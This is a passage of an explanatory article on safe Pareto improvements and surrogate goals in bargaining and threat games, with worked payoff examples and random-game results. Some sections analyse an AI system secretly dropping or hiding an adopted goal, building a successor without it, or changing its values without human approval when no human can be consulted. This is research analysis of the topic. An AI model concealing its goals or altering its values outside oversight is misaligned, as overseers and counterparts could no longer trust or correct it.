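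The threat game has the same problem. With R = 20, T = 100 and C = 5, the payoffs add up to zero whether Alice yields or Bob backs down, and no outcome gives a higher total. A token game therefore can't reduce the harm to Alice when Bob carries out his threat. A surrogate goal can, because it changes the real harm without changing how bad the outcome seems to the agent making the decision.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by adding an outside buyer. In the desert dispute, the countries would promise never to fight, sell the buyer a claim in advance, and split the price. If both labels were "demand", each country would get 1 from peace and pay 4 to the claim's holder, leaving it with −3, the same as after a war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, so the claim pays 8 one time in 16 and is worth 0.5. The countries never go to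 war, and each gains up to 0.25 whatever the labels are.

The countries must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to raise the price by making conflict more likely. Neither country may learn anything from the price about how the other will play, so a third party can keep it hidden until both have played. The buyer must have no influence over the game, and is making an ordinary bet that may lose money.

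The claim would pay 105 whenever Alice would have refused and Bob would have harmed her. She would be unharmed but would owe 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer value without losses or budget limits, but someone facing a death threat may own nothing she values as much as her life.

### Acting on a revealed default

If players can prove what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace only the bad outcomes. Alice and Bob could agree that whenever she would have refused and he would have harmed her, he does nothing instead. She would be better off by 100 and he by 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can reveal their defaults, such an improvement exists whenever the original game might end in an outcome that could be made better for everyone. The new payoffs don't need to follow the same pattern as the original ones, because the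 players' default actions are already settled.

The default is hard to prove. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a player might be known to copy a public figure, or to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. Alice and Bob have no such public guide, so they would have to reveal decisions they would normally make in private, and each might have a reason to present a tougher default than the real one.

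*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses programs that can read each other. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. The first person gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each person 1, and if the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0.

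A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. It first works out what would happen if both sides used their defaults. Suppose each assistant would then insist on its favourite slot. If both rules replace that outcome with slot 3, the assistants choose slot 3. If the rules disagree, each assistant plays its default.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

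The method also requires players to be able to read each other's programs, which again raises the problem of checking that the program a player shows is the one it runs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, this transparency might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Tests on random games

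To find out how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. They then computed the best improvement possible with each method, measured by the increase in the players' combined payoff, averaged over every outcome left after removing dominated actions.

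In the table, "new goals" refers to Oesterheld and Conitzer's method of giving representatives different payoffs. "Burning" means that players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. The average gain includes games without an improvement as zeros.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games in which each player could gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
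| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| New goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments worked in far more games than any other method and had about three times the average gain. But in 71% of the games where they worked, they could help only one of the players. If we count only games in which each player could gain, they worked in 13.3%, barely more than new goals with payments did.

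Random games are also a poor guide to threats. In a dispute over a fixed prize, every peaceful division ties for the highest total, but such ties almost never occur in random games. Because of these ties, a token game with payments fails in both the desert dispute and the threat game, though new goals work in the desert dispute. The 46.3% figure therefore shows that these improvements are common across games in general, but it may greatly overstate how often they could help someone facing a threat.

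### Whether similar games are played alike

The second assumption is easiest to accept for players who care only about payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Harsanyi and Selten discussed a similar requirement for theories that choose between equilibria. To show that the two assumptions are compatible, they imagine representatives who look up every game in a book. The book lists only one game of each structure and recommends an action for each player, so representatives who follow it play isomorphic games alike.

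Real players may respond to things that the payoffs leave out. Schelling argued that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, such as a familiar name or a prominent place, and new labels could change what stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should be treated as extra information, separate from the actions and payoffs that define the game. The assumption would then either not apply to games where context matters, or require the players to carry the context over to the new game along with the actions. This protects the theory but makes it harder to know when to use it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that people in a real game of Chicken win admiration for taking a grave risk. Drivers who only wrote "dare" on a slip of paper might not be admired.

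If the drivers do play differently, the token game may no longer be safe. For example, if both would have swerved in the original game but now choose "dare" because the penalty is milder, each gets −2 instead of 3.

The token game could still help on average. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six and gets about 2.67. If the drivers dared at the same rate in the token game, each would get about 3.83. The token game's average would fall to 2.67 only if they dared about 47% of the time, so a moderate change in behaviour would remove the guarantee without making the scheme harmful on average.

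Hidden payoffs can also keep the token game from matching the original game. Suppose a crash is really worth −20 to Driver 2, not −9. The token game should then give Driver 2 −7.5 when both choose "dare", but the agreed lottery gives about −6.6. Driver 2 would dare in the original game if Driver 1's chance of daring was below 8.7%, and in the token game if it was below 9.4%. The error is small here, but players still need to know something about each other's payoffs to design the token game, though not to detect a breach.

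Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments show which improvements would exist if both assumptions held. Because nobody played the games, the experiments did not test whether people or AI systems play isomorphic games the same way.

### What the promises still need

Being seen to break a promise deters a player only if bad consequences follow. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the players' reputations could enforce the promises. In Chicken with Concede, Driver 1 could gain up to 5 by accepting the concession and refusing to pay. The temptation is greater when the lots require both drivers to dare, because either would gain 10 by swerving at the last moment.

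In that case the drivers may not want anyone to enforce their agreement. Both would rather call off the crash, so neither has a reason to complain if the other suggests it. But if they expected to call it off, choosing "dare" would carry no risk, and the token game would no longer resemble the original. Someone else has to hold them to the agreement. This might be an outside buyer who loses money if the players refuse to pay what they owe after a conflict of labels.

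Courts could enforce an agreement between companies, but they are unlikely to enforce one that sets the terms of a death threat. Bob's reputation might be enough to make his promises credible if he makes many threats and other targets can see whether he keeps those promises.

A token game also works only if both players agree to it before they play, whereas Alice can adopt a surrogate goal alone. If Bob has already bound himself to harm her when she refuses, a later promise to follow the labels can't change what he will do.

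Players may also disagree about which improvement to use. In random games where token games with payments led to a real conflict over this, a player got on average only 9% of its largest possible gain under the other's favourite improvement. With new goals and no payments, such conflicts were much rarer, and the average when they occurred was 46%. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can avoid the dispute by accepting whichever improvement the others demand, provided that no further safe improvement is possible.

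Alice might gladly accept those terms, since she has the most to lose from a failed threat. Bob has less reason to take part if the improvement helps only her. The improvement would leave him no worse off by definition, but that doesn't include the trouble of negotiating or the chance that he could get a better deal by holding out.

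## Whether an agent will keep an adopted goal

A surrogate goal protects Alice only if she still has it when someone threatens her. Bob might verify today that she dreads platinum spheres, then find next year that she no longer minds them. Someone else could change her goal, and she may also want to change it herself.

### What the new goal recommends

Baumann says an agent that adopts a surrogate goal might want to remove it, keep it secret, or protect it with another surrogate goal. An invented example shows how strong these motives could be.

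Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that somebody will threaten to make a sphere that Alice doesn't want, because spheres are cheap to make. If nobody thought she minded spheres, there would be only a 20% chance each year that somebody would threaten her life. As in an earlier example, the threatener demands 30, Alice counts either a sphere or her death as a loss of 60, she gives in half the time, and the threatener carries out every threat she refuses.

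| What Alice does | Yearly chance of a threat | Average loss by her new goals | Average loss by her original goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal | 50%, to make a sphere | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Drops it openly, or hides it from the start | 20%, to kill her | 9 | 9 |
| Drops it secretly | 50%, to make a sphere | 30 | 0 |
| Protects it with a second surrogate | 50%, against the second surrogate | 7.5 | 7.5 |

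Judged by her new goals, Alice's best option is to add a second surrogate goal, and then a third for the same reason. Her next best option is to drop or hide the first.

Alice does not want to drop the adopted goal secretly, because Bob would then go on making spheres, which she still dreads when she makes the decision. Her owner has only the original goals and would like her to drop the adopted one secretly, so Bob has more reason to fear being cheated by the owner than by Alice. If Alice drops the goal openly, Bob can go back to threatening her life, which harms her original goals.

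An agent would gain nothing by dropping a surrogate goal if the goal attracted no extra threats and the agent minded spheres exactly as much as death. But in DiGiovanni's version, the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate, which gives it a slight reason to drop the goal even without extra threats.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that this motive defeats the simplest version of the idea. He imagines an AI system that pursues human values but also treats one meaningless event, somebody writing a certain long number on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. An extortionist would then threaten to write the number. If a hardware fault reversed the system's goals, it would fill the universe with slips of paper instead of the things people dread most.

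A system that treats the writing of a particular number as terrible would realise that nobody is likely to write it unless the system has this aversion. Its own goals therefore give it a reason to leave the aversion out of its successor. This means its utility function is not reflectively consistent, since an agent that has it would not choose to keep it.

As a possible patch, Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The system would then have a reason to keep the goal, so it could go on preventing the event. In the example, Alice saves 13.5 a year by dropping her goal openly. If there were also a 30% chance each year of a sphere turning up by accident, which she could easily prevent, keeping the goal would save her 18.

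The patch has drawbacks, though. Any effort she puts into accidental spheres does nothing for her original goals, which is why Baumann wanted the sphere to be rare. She could also pay a firm to prevent accidental spheres permanently and then drop the goal. The patch also doesn't discourage her from adding a second surrogate.

Yudkowsky prefers not to give early AI systems a full description of human values, especially of outcomes worse than death. A system could instead avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators have approved.

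### Wanting to keep the goal

Baumann doesn't think the objection is insurmountable. He first replies that Alice could commit to not changing her utility function again, for instance by caring about keeping it for its own sake. She would then count any change as a loss, including the removal of this new concern.

The agent would have to care about keeping her adopted goal more than about what she could gain by changing it. In the example, a second surrogate goal would save her 15 a year as measured by her new goals, or 300 over 20 years. Caring about keeping the goal also wouldn't stop her from hiding it.

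Baumann admits that it isn't clear how to implement such a commitment. Making changes impossible could be a mistake if Alice later discovered a good reason to make one. But if she can make exceptions for good reasons, Bob has to know whether she would count a wave of sphere threats as a good reason.

Bob would also need evidence about whatever acts for Alice. Yudkowsky's system builds a successor without the goal instead of editing itself, so a lock on Alice's own program would be of little use if she could hand her decisions to another program. The lock would have to bind her owner too. Bob would learn more from seeing her keep the goal through a series of sphere threats than from years of uneventful conduct, because she could have ended the threats by openly dropping the goal.

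### Following a policy instead

Baumann's second reply removes the need for a new goal. An agent that uses updateless decision theory chooses the best overall policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, rather than the best action at each moment. If treating sphere threats like death threats is the policy that best serves Alice's original goals, she will follow it even though she doesn't care about spheres, so she has no new goal to drop.

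Suppose Bob can read her policy. If her policy is to refuse all sphere threats, he will threaten her life, and she will lose 45 on average. If it is to give in to half of them, he will threaten the sphere, and she will lose 15. She therefore chooses the second policy. When the threat arrives, an ordinary agent with her original goals would refuse to pay, but an updateless agent still pays half the time.

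But if Bob can't read Alice's policy, she may do best to pretend. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he would see through the pretence and threaten her life. Her expected loss from pretending is then 9, compared with 15 from the honest policy. If Bob always believes an honest agent, the honest policy is better for her only if she thinks the chance of detection is above one third.

So Bob needs to know how Alice makes decisions and how likely she thinks he is to catch her. If she has stuck to policies even when it hurt her, that is some evidence that she is updateless, but an agent protecting its reputation might have done the same. DiGiovanni treats the resolution to be updateless as a commitment, and Bob would need evidence for it as he would for any other.

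### When conflict becomes harmless

Alice could keep her surrogate goal and still undermine it by changing how she bargains. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argues that surrogate goals, and safe Pareto improvements generally, work fully as intended only if everybody otherwise acts as if these arrangements didn't exist. A party that knows conflict will be harmless has a reason to ignore threats it would once have heeded, or to make threats it once wouldn't have dared to.

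His example has a merchant's caravan carrying goods worth 10 through a forest with bandits. Each side spends 1 on food. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the rest, which leaves each with 3. If the caravan resists, the goods are lost and both sides suffer injuries. The merchant's payoff comes first.

| Merchant's instructions | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed | Bandits become farmers |
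|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 1 |

By default, the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in. In the proposed improvement, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as it would to armed bandits, so each side gets 4.

However, a merchant who expects unarmed bandits can tell the caravan to resist everyone. The caravan still treats armed and unarmed bandits alike, but it now gets 9. The bandits get −1, which is better than the −2 they would get if they came armed, but worse than what they would have got if nobody had thought of the improvement.

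This can happen without anyone planning it. Kovařík imagines many merchants and groups of bandits, each with a fixed strategy, who meet at random. After each round, the model multiplies each strategy's share by e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its average payoff, then scales the shares to add up to 100%.

1. Bandits always get 1 more by coming unarmed, so unarmed bandits take over from armed ones.
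2. Once more than half the bandits are unarmed, caravans do better by resisting, so resistance spreads.
3. Once more than 60% of caravans resist, bandits do better by farming.

Leaving farming aside, suppose that 1% of bandits start out unarmed and 1% of caravans start out resisting. After five rounds, 60% of bandits are unarmed, and after twelve, 99% of caravans resist. In between, though, the share of resisting caravans falls below one in ten billion. In a real population, resisting caravans would have died out, and somebody would have to try resisting again. Merchants who can work out that resisting benefits them don't need to wait for selection. Kovařík adds that merchants might also come to favour more aggressive representatives without noticing.

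Harmless conflict also encourages threats. If the bandits' payoff from foraging is 0, an armed ambush is worthwhile only when the chance of resistance is below 60%, while an unarmed ambush is worthwhile up to 80%.

Taking up farming can leave both sides worse off, though it may seem a good result when the bandits do it. Kovařík also considers rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters, in place of the bandits. While the rangers stay in the forest, they and the merchant each get 3. If they leave to farm, they get 1, and a merchant who sends a caravan gets −1, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0.

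If the same parties meet indefinitely, unarmed demands can last, because the bandits can threaten to bring weapons again if caravans start resisting. If the bandits can visibly commit to coming armed, they will do so and get a payoff of 3.

In a published exchange with Kovařík, one commenter distinguished two promises the caravan might make. The first is to treat unarmed bandits as it treats armed ones, which it could keep by resisting both. The second is to treat unarmed bandits as it would have treated armed ones if unarmed demands had never been possible. Kovařík agreed that the second promise would meet his objection, but he didn't know how anyone could make it. A world without unarmed demands might have had a very different history, so it is hard to say what the caravan would have done there. He thought advanced AI systems might be able to make such promises more easily.

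Oesterheld replied that he thought this assumption realistic in some cases. For example, two clients could sign contracts that pay their lawyers as if a harmless conflict were costly. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, and Kovařík suspected that people are better at choosing such lawyers than they realise.

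### Demands that ignore the improvement

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He proposes two conditions that an agent's demands might have to meet before others would agree to a safe Pareto improvement:

- *Participation independence*: the agent demands the same as it would if the other side did not take part.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent demands the same as it would if it had known, before setting its demands, that the other side would not take part.

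The table shows three agents' demands for a share of a disputed resource.

| Other side takes part | Other side unexpectedly stays out | Agent knew it would stay out | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | Participation independence only |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Both |

Kovařík's resisting caravan is like the second agent. It meets the first condition because it resists whether or not the bandits bring weapons. But it fails the second condition, because a merchant who had known the bandits would be armed would have told it to give in.

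DiGiovanni argues for participation independence on the grounds that, with it, the other side's bargaining position is no worse than if that side had refused to take part. This is true of each group of bandits, which loses 1 by coming unarmed and 2 by coming armed, but it doesn't help them recover the 3 they used to get.

He finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that the agent's demands don't make conflict more likely with parties that won't take part. A caravan that expects unarmed bandits and resists armed ones loses 2, when giving in would have got it 3. The bandits also have good reason to insist on this condition, since a caravan that met it would give in and each side would get 4.

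Foreknowledge independence is also harder to check. If both sides choose their programs independently, Bob can test participation independence by reading Alice's program to see what it would demand if he stayed out. Foreknowledge independence depends on which program Alice's owner would have chosen with different expectations, and the finished program may not show that.

Even if Alice meets both conditions, others may not. DiGiovanni notes that a party that doesn't use such improvements might bargain harder against anyone known to use them, without looking at their individual programs.

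### Adopting the goal before setting demands

The order of decisions matters because an agent that already has a surrogate goal will be worse off, by its own values, if its demands lead a threatener to carry out a surrogate threat. DiGiovanni says such an agent therefore wouldn't want to inflate its demands. An agent that sets its demands before adopting the goal doesn't have this reason to limit them.

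In the bandit example, suppose the merchant adopts the surrogate goal before instructing the caravan. The merchant then values resisting unarmed bandits at −2, as if there had been a real fight, and prefers giving in. The caravan gives in, and each side gets 4. If the merchant writes the instructions before adopting the goal, resisting is worth 9 and giving in only 4, so the caravan resists. Adopting the goal later changes nothing if the instructions are already binding.

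This removes an individual merchant's temptation to resist, but not the selection pressure. Merchants who adopt the goal late earn 9 from unarmed bandits, while early adopters earn 4, so late adopters will spread unless bandits can tell them apart. Bandits who can tell will bring weapons when they meet late adopters, who then earn at most 3. Bandits therefore need evidence that a merchant's goal is real and evidence of when the merchant adopted it. A dated, sealed copy of the merchant's instructions could help, but the merchant might already have had the scheme in mind when writing them.

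Full delegation might make verification easier. DiGiovanni asks whether an owner could give an AI system a surrogate goal and then leave all the bargaining to it, so that others would need to verify only the change of goal. Oesterheld gives an example of how this could fail. If he planned to hand his resources to such a system in 20 years, he might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it, because he expected its protection.

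Waiting is also risky because two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either could see what the other had done. Rules against changing goals could also prevent a system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed every human, the surviving systems could never adopt surrogate goals. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any human. But a rule with that exception would be weaker evidence that the system will keep its present goals, so observers would need to know exactly what the rule allows.

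### Replies to the agenda

In published comments on the agenda, one reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agreed that they probably would, but said the systems or their developers might make incompatible commitments first. Kovařík asked for a list of concrete situations in which safe Pareto improvements should help. DiGiovanni agreed that examples were important but wasn't sure what kind Kovařík had in mind.

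Another commenter expected intelligent agents to solve the problem with a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 to split, and $5 each is fair. If Bob offers Alice $4, she accepts with a probability slightly less than 5/6. Bob keeps $6 when she accepts, so he averages just under $5 and would earn more by offering $5.

DiGiovanni replied that this works only if Bob knows Alice's policy before he commits. If he expected a different policy and has already bound himself to offer $4, Alice will refuse about one time in six, and when she does, both will get nothing.
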